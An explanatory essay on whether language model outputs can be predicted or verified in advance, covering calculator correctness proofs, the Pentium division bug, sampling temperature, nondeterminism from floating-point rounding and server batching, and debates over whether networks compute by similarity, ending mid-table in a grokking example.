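# Making language model outputs predictable and verifiable in advance

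## What a calculator guarantees and what a language model does

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text instead of writing rules for its answers. Training sets the billions of numbers on which its output depends. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions. In such work, it matters whether anyone can know in advance that an output will be right, or at least verify that it is right before acting on it.

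A pocket calculator is a useful comparison because people trust its answers before seeing them. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Saba describes two machines that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One applies the definitions of addition and multiplication, and the other has learned from examples. Both may print 21, but they differ in what anyone could have known about that answer beforehand.

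### Why people can trust the calculator beforehand

A calculator's guarantee depends on four things. The first is a specification, an exact statement of what counts as a correct output. Here it is the rules of arithmetic, with the convention that brackets come first. The second is an algorithm, a fixed series of steps. The third is an argument that the steps meet the specification for every input in the calculator's range, and the fourth is a machine that carries out the steps. The guarantee comes mostly from the argument, and a small argument of this kind fits in a paragraph.

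Take a machine that holds whole numbers in binary and adds them column by column from the right, as children do on paper. Column i receives one digit from each number, aᵢ and bᵢ, and a carry cᵢ from the column before it. It produces a digit sᵢ and a new carry, so that

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁

Each of the three inputs is 0 or 1, so a column has only eight cases, and a person can check all eight by hand. Now multiply each column's equation by its place value, 2ⁱ, and add the equations together. The first carry is 0, every carry between two columns appears once on each side and cancels, and what remains is

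A + B = S + 2ⁿcₙ

where A and B are the numbers going in, S is the number coming out, n is the number of columns and cₙ is the carry out of the last one. If that last carry is 0, S is exactly A + B. Eight cases and a line of algebra have settled every addition the machine can do, including all those that nobody will ever ask for. Multiplication then reduces to addition. In binary 3 is 11, so 3 × 7 is 7 plus a copy of 7 shifted one place to the left, or 7 + 14.

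Testing alone could not have provided this guarantee. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test the multiplication instruction on his university's computer, which handled numbers of 27 binary digits. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, and at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second the machine would have needed about 30,000 years to try each pair once. A chip that does a billion a second would finish in about seven months, but would need some 10²² years for the numbers of 64 binary digits now common. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...", and that confidence has to come from reasoning about how the mechanism works inside. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input does prove a function correct if it has few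 enough inputs, as with the eight cases of a single column.

### Where the guarantee stops

The first limit on the calculator's guarantee follows from the adder's formula. Four binary columns can hold numbers only up to 15, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger sums. When the adder computes 3 × (5 + 2) by adding 7 and 14, the last carry is 1 and the columns hold 5, since 21 = 5 + 16. This condition is called overflow. A calculator that ignored the carry would show 5 as the answer, while a better one would detect the overflow and show an error.

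Most quotients have endless decimals, so a calculator rounds them to the digits it has room for. Andrew Schulman, introducing Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, divided 4195835 by 3145727 on an eight-digit pocket calculator and got 1.3338204. Multiplying that by 3145727 gave him 4195834.8, which is too low by 0.2. The calculator was still correct, because the specification of such arithmetic requires the exact quotient rounded to the digits available.

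However, a guarantee about one operation does not extend to a chain of them. The Aperiodical describes a collection of different calculators' results for a chain of six trigonometric functions that should return exactly 9. The results range from 0 to 71.252182. Some designers have responded with stronger guarantees. *Small-data computing* (Boehm, 2017) describes an Android calculator that computes extra digits on demand, and Google's *Arithmetic in the Android M Calculator* sets the goal that the displayed answer always be off by less than one in its last digit.

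In 1994, the guarantee of correct arithmetic failed in Intel's Pentium processor. The chip used a fast method of division that looks up each digit of the quotient in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) reconstructs the table by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope. About one in 9 billion random divisions uses a bad entry, and the error is then usually in the ninth or tenth digit, though it can be much larger. For Schulman's pair of numbers, the Pentium gave 1.333739 instead of 1.33382045, according to figures from Vaughan Pratt of Stanford in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine. Intel's testers had found the fault in May 1994 and thought it trivial. After the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed it that October while working on prime numbers, the publicity forced Intel to replace the chips at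 a cost of $475 million.

People still disagree about which of the four supports failed. According to Intel, a script that loaded the table into the chip's design dropped a few entries, so the chip did not match a sound design. Shirriff found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, all along a misplaced mathematical boundary. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that the engineers had a faulty proof that a smaller version of the previous chip's table would work. Shirriff rejects this account because the previous chip divided by a different method and had no such table. His own explanation, that the boundary was wrong, seems the best of the three, because entries lost in a copying error would be unlikely to fall along a boundary. If he is right, the chip correctly implemented a design based on faulty mathematics.

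### How a language model arrives at 21

A language model receives "3 × (5 + 2) =" as a series of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The procedure is the same for every kind of text. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for" might be followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 or "the" with a probability of 0.33. Either word would be acceptable there, but "3 × (5 + 2) =" has only one correct continuation.

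The model is a neural network, a large arrangement of multiplications and additions, and its last step yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. In an invented example with a vocabulary of only three tokens, "21" scores 5, "24" scores 3 and "15" scores 1. At temperature 1, e⁵, e³ and e¹ are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2.

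| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential step, so "21" goes from about 7 times as likely as "24" to about 55 times as likely.

The software still has to choose a token. Random sampling draws one according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 about 13 runs in 100 would print something other than 21, and at temperature 0.5 about 2 in 100. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, and sampling approaches this as the temperature approaches 0. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding always produces the same string from the same context and model, but that in practice people avoid it with large models because the text is generic and repetitive. Plain random sampling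 can produce strange sentences, because a real vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens that together come up fairly often. A temperature somewhat below 1 is a compromise between the two methods.

A low temperature makes the model's highest-scoring answer more frequent, whether or not that answer is correct. If the scores of "21" and "24" were swapped, greedy decoding would print 24 on every run, much as the flawed Pentium gave the same wrong quotient every time.

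The scores come from training. In the first and largest stage, the training program runs the model on existing text, token by token, and computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, to make the penalty smaller. With the probabilities above at temperature 1, a text that continues with "21" gets a penalty of 0.14, and one that continues with "24" gets a penalty of 2.14. If the text contains the mistake, training makes the model more likely to produce it. Most written arithmetic is presumably right, and Jurafsky and Martin give "The square root of 4 is 2" as a sentence from which a model could learn some mathematics. In three further stages, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on preferences between two responses, and then on problems with a clear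 right answer, where the training rewards correct solutions. The last stage trains for correctness, but only on the problems in the training set.

Like a calculator, a language model doing arithmetic has a specification, an algorithm and a chip that runs it. The specification is still arithmetic, and the algorithm is the network's multiplications and additions. But nobody has a proof that this algorithm gives the right answer for every expression. Saba maintains that the weights contain only a means of finding similar examples, not a general procedure for arithmetic. Whether or not he is right, training doesn't supply a proof that the model's answers will be correct.

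### Deterministic, reproducible, predictable, verifiable

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, and a system can have one of the properties without the next.

A system is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever the complete input, including the state of the machine, is the same. A sampler that starts its random numbers from the computer's clock passes this test, because the clock is part of the machine's state. It is not *reproducible*, which means that a user gets the same output again for the same request, whatever else the server is doing. Two people who send it the same sum a second apart may receive 21 and 24. (Rounding inside the network can also make answers vary, even without sampling.)

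An output is *predictable* if someone can say, before the system runs, what it will be or whether it will be right. A model with greedy decoding, running alone on a machine, might give the same answer to a new legal question a thousand times. That answer is reproducible, but perhaps nobody could have said before the first run whether it would be correct.

An output or a system is *verifiable* if a check or a proof can establish some stated property of it. For example, nobody can say in advance which factors a program will print for a 200-digit number, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

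A program can verify a property of an output without a full specification of what the output should be. For example, it can check that a summary has fewer than 200 words, but a summary that passes this check can still be entirely false.

### Guarantee, forecast and check

The argument about the adder gives a *guarantee*, meaning a statement proved for every input in a defined class, given stated assumptions. Here the class is all pairs of numbers whose sum fits in the columns, and the main assumption is that the circuit matches the design.

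A *forecast* is a weaker assurance. It is a probability, given before the system runs, that its output will be acceptable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that forecasts are the practical goal for general-purpose AI, where full verification is no longer feasible and an average success rate is too coarse. To show why an average is too coarse, the paper describes six imaginary systems for driving a car, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger who knows the route can judge the risk before setting off. Another fails in no simple pattern, so its passenger has little more than the average to go on. Even a perfect forecast does not prevent errors. In the worked example, 0.87 is exactly the right forecast for a single draw at temperature 1, but 13 users in 100 still get a wrong answer.

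A *check* tests one finished output after the system has run and before anyone uses the result. For a quotient x/y, a user can compute x − (x/y) × y, which should be 0. With x = 4195835 and y = 3145727, lecture slides from the University of Washington (2005) give the flawed Pentium's result as 256. The user can see that this quotient is wrong without knowing about lookup tables, but passing the test would not show that any other division was correct. The test also needs a tolerance, or it would reject Schulman's correctly rounded answer for being off by 0.2. It must also take less work than doing the job again. The obvious way to check a model's answer to 3 × (5 + 2) is to use a calculator, which makes the model unnecessary. Factoring meets this requirement because multiplying the factors takes far less work than finding them.

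Outputs are easiest to predict and verify when "right" has an exact meaning, but many requests to language models have no exact specification. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, observe that most text tasks have many good outputs, which makes it hard to say when one is correct. Two good summaries of the same report may have hardly a sentence in common. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a marketing speech written from an outline. The client wants the text to be original or even surprising, so predicting its exact words would defeat the purpose. The client would rather know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive or biased content and persuade the audience to buy. A program can check the draft's length, and a careful reader can judge its tone and whether it follows the outline. Its persuasiveness can be forecast, perhaps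 from how earlier speeches did, but can't be checked beforehand, because the sales figures come in only after the speech.

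## Why the same prompt can give different answers

At temperature 0 a model uses greedy decoding, so it should produce the same text each time it gets the same prompt, but the companies that host models don't promise this. Anthropic warns in its reference page *Method* that even at temperature 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who fix the random seed. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the variation must arise while the network computes the scores. It comes from rounding, combined with the way a server shares its processors among customers.

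### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Neural networks compute in floating point, a format that stores each number as a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explains the consequences in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), using a decimal format that keeps three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this format rounds it to 1250.

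Suppose a machine with this format adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Ordinary computers do the same with more digits. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the exact one.

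Language models usually compute with few digits. A common format, BF16, uses 16 bits per number and can represent 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 comes first or second, each small number is rounded away separately and the total is 1.

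### The order depends on other people's requests

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition would change between two runs. The usual explanation, which is mistaken, is that the change comes from parallel threads. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once, and if each thread adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish. Yuan and colleagues describe the order as "determined by thread scheduling", and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their paper as an example of the mistake.

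Some programs add numbers in order of arrival, but the calculation that turns a prompt into scores normally doesn't, because programmers have found equally fast methods that combine the partial sums in a fixed order. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the programs in use. Thinking Machines Lab also tested the thread explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, in BF16. The threads ran in parallel every time, and all the results were identical to the last bit.

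A server usually processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch size varies with how many requests have arrived. The software chooses a method of summation to suit that size. When there are many requests, a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU) can give each GPU core a whole sum to compute. With only a few requests, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum. For example, it might divide a sum of 1,000 terms among four cores, with 250 terms each, and then add the four subtotals. The split sum is mathematically the same but rounds differently.

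Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows should have no effect on the first row's result, but one entry in that result differed by 1,669 between the two calculations. The example exaggerates the effect, since individual terms in the sums are as large as a million and mostly cancel. Repeating either calculation gave exactly the same numbers.

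A kernel without this flaw is *batch-invariant*. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, define the property for a whole system. If F(x; B) is the output for prompt x when the state of the batch is B, and the model, seed, machine and settings stay fixed, then the system is batch-invariant if

F(x; B) = F(x; B′) for all B and B′

The batch state includes the other requests, the position of this request among them, and how much of its prompt the server has already processed and stored. *CoRun* (2026) points out that requiring the same answer whatever the batch state is stronger than requiring determinism for a batch of one particular size. An ordinary server can be deterministic in the weaker sense, because if every customer repeated their requests with the same timing, each would get the same answers as before. But customers cannot see or repeat each other's requests, so they cannot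 reproduce the server's answers.

### How one token changes the rest of the text

Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect, because the leading token is usually far enough ahead. A difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and that word became part of the input for every later token.

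Once two outputs differ, they diverge quickly. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time through a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated them on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City.

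The laboratory then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 texts were the same. This is the best evidence against the thread explanation, because the GPUs were still running their threads in parallel. For matrix multiplication, the new kernels use one configuration for every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20 per cent. For attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, they split the calculation into pieces of a fixed length instead of a fixed number of pieces. For example, they always divide 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds by default and 55 with deterministic inference, which an improved attention kernel reduced to 42.

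### How much the variation matters

The difference over Feynman's birthplace is harmless, but a model that reasons at length before answering generates thousands of tokens, and a near-tie can occur at any of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) tested four models with greedy decoding, each in twelve configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was the least stable. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens.

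The first of these figures, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although over 90 per cent of its texts differed somewhere between configurations. With FP32, a 32-bit number format, only 2.2 per cent differed. The extra digits make near-ties less likely to flip but don't rule it out, and FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It kept the share of differing texts below 3.4 per cent and used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32.

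Xin and colleagues gave a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K test and changed only how many they sent at once: 8, then 64, then all of them. They did this using SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, first with its standard settings and then in its deterministic mode.

| | Standard settings | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8 problems at once | 93.71% | 93.63% |
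| Accuracy, 64 at once | 93.93% | 93.63% |
| Accuracy, all at once | 94.01% | 93.63% |
| Problems whose text changed with the load | 790 | 0 |
| Problems whose final answer changed | 33 | 0 |

With standard settings, server load altered more than half of the texts but only 33 final answers, and accuracy barely changed. Someone who cares about average accuracy can probably ignore the effect on a test of this size, but for a customer with one of those 33 problems, the answer depended on how many other people were using the server.

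### What inference software supports now

People who run their own servers can now turn on reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode of vLLM, another open-source serving program. The mode is still in beta, but its developers have tested it on models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. SGLang has a similar option, also off by default, which works above temperature 0 as well because users can attach a seed to each request. They can reuse the seed to get the same response, or change it to get a new response that is also repeatable.

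The main drawback of deterministic modes is that they are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent when SGLang's deterministic mode was released. Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns on models spread over four GPUs, where the two programs' deterministic modes took between 1.6 and 10 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the workload. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for deterministic output slowed every request in its batch. With eleven requests in progress, throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

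Both groups propose ways to avoid most of this penalty. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens by its fastest method, then recompute them in groups of fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. If a recomputed token differs, the server discards the text from that point and continues from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the system switches between kernels depending on the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this switching. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token. Its outputs match only when the model, type of machine and settings are the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that greedy outputs also change when the same model runs in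 a different number format.

Customers of hosted models have less control. OpenAI returns a fingerprint that identifies its server configuration, but says there is a small chance that responses will differ even when the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, calls such variation "not uncommon". Some of the controls may be disappearing. A user of OpenAI's forum notes in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

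### Why determinism is not reliability

If every server adopted batch-invariant kernels, the same prompt would always give the same answer. Three examples from computing suggest that this consistency would not make the answers predictable or more trustworthy.

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of digits, which programmers use to detect whether the file has changed. SHA-256, for example, returns 256 binary digits. It is deterministic, so the same file gives the same digits on every computer. But by design, nobody knows how to find those digits without doing the computation. Bitcoin relies on this. Its miners look for inputs whose hash begins with a long run of zeros, and have to try one input after another because they can't tell in advance which will succeed.

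A hash program can still be reliable, because someone can prove that it follows the published steps for every file. People then know before it runs that its output will be right, even though they don't know what the output will be. For a new prompt to a language model, they usually don't know what the output will be or whether it will be right.

If a model is deterministic, one can predict its answer to a known prompt by running a copy of it first. A company could run its hundred standard questions, have an expert approve the answers, and rely on getting the same ones later. But this covers only the exact prompts the company tried, and even a slight rewording is a new input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so testing them all is even less feasible than testing every input to Dijkstra's multiplier.

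Determinism does not make answers correct either. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, SGLang's deterministic mode answered 93.63 per cent of the problems correctly at every load and gave the same wrong answer each time to the other 84. This consistency might even mislead a user who asks twice and takes the matching answers as confirmation.

The third example shows that a reliable procedure can make random choices. Cryptographic programs, which need primes hundreds of digits long, use the Miller–Rabin test to check whether a large odd number n is prime. The test writes n − 1 as 2ˢd, with d odd. It then picks a random number a between 2 and n − 2, computes the remainder of aᵈ on division by n, and squares it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, the resulting sequence of remainders must either begin with 1 or contain n − 1, so if neither happens, n is certainly not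 prime.

For n = 221, which is 13 × 17, n − 1 is 4 × 55. Choosing a = 174 gives the remainders 47 and 220, so 221 passes this round although it isn't prime. Choosing a = 137 gives 188 and 205, which shows that 221 is composite. Mathematicians have proved that any given composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a. The chance of wrongly accepting it after k independent rounds is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion after 20 rounds. This guarantee holds for every composite number, including one that an adversary has picked, as long as the choices of a are random.

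If a programmer made the test deterministic in the most obvious way, by always using a = 2, some composite numbers would always pass. For example, 2047 is 23 × 89, but it passes because 2¹¹ is 2048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2047, and 2¹⁰²³ is a power of 2¹¹. The program would call 2047 prime on every run, so repeating the test would not reveal the error.

A language model that samples its answers is also random, but nobody has proved a bound like this for it. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer helps if the right answer is the most probable one. If a wrong answer is more probable, more runs make that answer more likely to be chosen.

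Randomness can also help testers find out how a model fails. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that testing a model with one greedy run misses much of its behaviour. In the earlier example, a greedy test would record 21 every time and never show the wrong answers some users get at temperature 1. This is a good argument against relying on greedy tests but a weaker one against reproducibility, because a tester can use seeds to draw many different answers and still repeat each one. Yuan and colleagues recommend several random runs, reported with their average and spread, when resources allow. When they averaged 64 sampled runs per AIME problem in BF16, the standard deviation between configurations fell below 0.9 points for all four models.

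### What reproducibility is good for

Reproducibility helps people find the cause of a failure. If a model produces a dangerous instruction once in a thousand runs, an engineer who can replay the exact run can examine it, change one thing and see whether the fault goes away. Without an exact replay, the fault may disappear just because the server is less busy. Gond and colleagues mention programming errors that appear only with certain batches, which are especially hard to catch without replaying the run.

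Regression tests benefit for the same reason. Before releasing a new version, programmers rerun old inputs and compare the outputs with stored ones. In the GSM8K experiment, a test that compared whole texts would have reported 790 failures although nobody had changed the software. On a batch-invariant server, any change in the text must come from a change in the model, the software, the settings or the machine.

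If outputs are reproducible, an auditor can check where a text came from by running the request again with the same model, prompt, seed, settings and type of machine, then comparing the two outputs bit by bit. A match supports a company's claim that a particular model produced a particular answer, such as a loan refusal, but doesn't show whether the refusal was justified.

The last use is in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct solutions. One program generates answers and another adjusts the weights. The basic method assumes that both compute the same probability for each token, but they use different kernels and so often disagree slightly. In one setup, Xin and colleagues found that the two programs agreed exactly on only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of the tokens. When they then tried a training recipe known to be unstable, the model's average reward fell from 0.733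 to 0.436 over about 200 steps with the ordinary programs, but rose to 0.843 with exactly matching ones. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse in its own experiment. Either exact agreement or a standard statistical correction for the mismatch prevented it.

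## Whether language models answer by similarity

A server that returns 21 for 3 × (5 + 2) on every run might be copying the answer from an old example or calculating it. The difference matters for predictability because the accuracy of a program that copies its nearest example depends on its examples.

### Saba's argument

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, argues on the blog of Communications of the ACM that neural networks work by similarity and that this limits what they can ever do. His argument runs as follows:

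1. A system trained on examples answers a new expression by finding the most similar one in its training data. Saba compares its memory to a "fuzzy" hashtable, a table that returns a stored answer even when the question doesn't match exactly.
2. A rule such as "add m and n" holds for every m and n. Using it requires variables, and requires telling whether two things are the same object, not just alike. Neural networks can only judge likeness.
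3. Such systems will therefore "always fail" on inputs outside their training distribution, which is the range of inputs that the training data represent.

Saba blames the architecture, so he doesn't expect more data or a larger network to fix the problem. His evidence dates from when OpenAI's o1 was new. He gave o1 and GPT-4o a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, and neither solved it. In one of his language examples, John wants to know where the ancient capital of Portugal is without wanting to know where Guimarães is. Saba holds that a network must treat the two names as interchangeable because they refer to the same city. In another example, a single sentence uses "Barcelona" for a city, its football team and its voters. All the models he tested identified the winner of the match as the city rather than the team. He expects such failures to continue because there are infinitely many sentences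 of this kind.

The language examples don't support a claim about architecture. "Guimarães" and "the ancient capital of Portugal" refer to the same city, but a language model receives them as different tokens, and nothing in its design forces it to give the same output for both. No training set can list infinitely many sentences, which rules out a lookup table but not a network that has learned something more general. No list could hold every sum either, yet eight cases were enough for the binary adder.

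Saba's claim covers every network that anyone could build, so one counterexample refutes it, and a small one is easy to write down. A common network unit, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let t be the sum of the three binary digits that enter a column of the adder. Then

carry = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2)

digit = t − 2 × carry

For t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the carries are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the digits are 0, 1, 0 and 1, as in the adder. With one copy of these units for each column, the network adds any two numbers that fit, and the calculator's proof applies to it unchanged. However, a person chose these weights, so Saba's argument could still be right about networks that learn their weights from examples, as language models do.

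### What "similarity" can mean

In its simplest form, answering by similarity means copying the nearest stored example. Suppose a program has stored 3 × (5 + 1) = 18 and 3 × (5 + 3) = 24, but not 3 × (5 + 2). Copying either neighbour gives a wrong answer. Averaging them gives 21, which is correct because the answers rise in equal steps. But for 3 × (5 + 200), the program would still return a number between 18 and 24 instead of 615, which is the kind of failure Saba has in mind.

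Language models also compare things in their attention operation. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies the token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives a score sⱼ for each token j, which is larger when the query and key are more alike. Softmax, the function that also produces the token probabilities, turns the scores into weights wⱼ, and the result is a weighted average of the values vⱼ:

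output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

Attention calculates similarity between tokens in the prompt, not between the prompt and the training data. Training determines what counts as a match. A query might, for example, match the key of whichever token is the second number in a sum. If that token's score is 20 higher than those of 1,000 other tokens, it gets more than 99.999 per cent of the weight, and the weighted average is almost a copy of its value. So a system that computes only similarities can still pick out one object from others by its role, much as a programmer does with a variable.

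### Domingos's kernel result

There is also a mathematical argument that trained networks work by similarity to their training data. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a theorem connecting neural networks with an older method of machine learning. A kernel machine stores training examples xᵢ and answers a question x by comparing it with each of them:

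y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

The function K, called the kernel, measures similarity, and the coefficient aᵢ sets how much example i counts. K is typically largest when x equals xᵢ and shrinks with distance, so the nearest examples determine the answer.

The proof takes only a few steps. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights w in the direction that most reduces the total error L. If the steps are infinitely small, the weights follow a smooth path, with dw/dt = −∇L. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the network's answer to any question x changes during training:

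dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ)

Here L′ᵢ is the rate at which the error grows as the answer to example i increases, and ∇y(x) lists how much the answer to x would change if each weight changed slightly. Correcting the answer to one example therefore also shifts the answer to x, and shifts it more when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Adding up the shifts over the whole of training gives the kernel formula, with

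K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt

The term b is the untrained network's answer, and aᵢ is a weighted average of −L′ᵢ along the path. Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction".

The theorem doesn't justify such a strong conclusion, because a network can be exactly a kernel machine and still apply a rule correctly far outside its training data. The smallest possible network does this. It has one weight and computes y = wx. It starts at w = 0 and is trained on a single example, x = 2 with the answer 6, until w reaches 3. Given x = 100, it outputs 300, which is correct if the rule is to multiply by 3. For this network ∇y(x) is x, so the similarity between 100 and the training example is proportional to 100 × 2, or 200, while the example's similarity to itself is proportional to 2 × 2, or 4. In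 the theorem's sense, 100 is fifty times as similar to 2 as 2 is to itself.

With larger networks, the formula is even less like lookup. In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are the same for every input, but here aᵢ and b change with x. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the dependence difficult to interpret. The kernel also comes from the network's training, so it can treat very different inputs as similar. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which can be any distance apart and still count as similar. The formula also applies to whatever function the network learns, so it doesn't show whether a network has learned to add or has memorised sums.

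The theorem also relies on infinitely small steps. Courtois and colleagues extended it to steps of ordinary size, but with an error that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. For a million steps of 0.001, that sum is 1, and the error is the sum times an unknown constant, so it may not be small. When Domingos wrote, it was still an open problem whether the theorem holds for other variants of gradient descent.

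In experiments, Courtois and colleagues' networks found perfect solutions to simple tasks, and the kernel helped to explain how. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its outline, the network failed on shapes too different from those in its training set. The theorem covers both outcomes, so it can't be used to predict which one will occur.

### Small networks that learn an exact rule

Researchers can answer the question directly for a network small enough that they can work out how it computes its answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network with one transformer layer (the building block of language models) to add modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0, so that 112 + 2 is 1. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

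The model soon memorised the answers to all the addition questions in its training data, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on questions it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Copying the nearest example can't explain this improvement, because neighbouring questions such as 50 + 60 and 50 + 61 have different answers.

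The network had learned to add angles. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

An ordinary clock works the same way. The hours 7 and 8 are at 210° and 240°, which add up to 450°. That is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by computing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

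With only one value of k, the correct answer would barely win. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn of 113. The network uses five values of k and adds up the scores:

| k | Score of the correct answer | Score of an answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|
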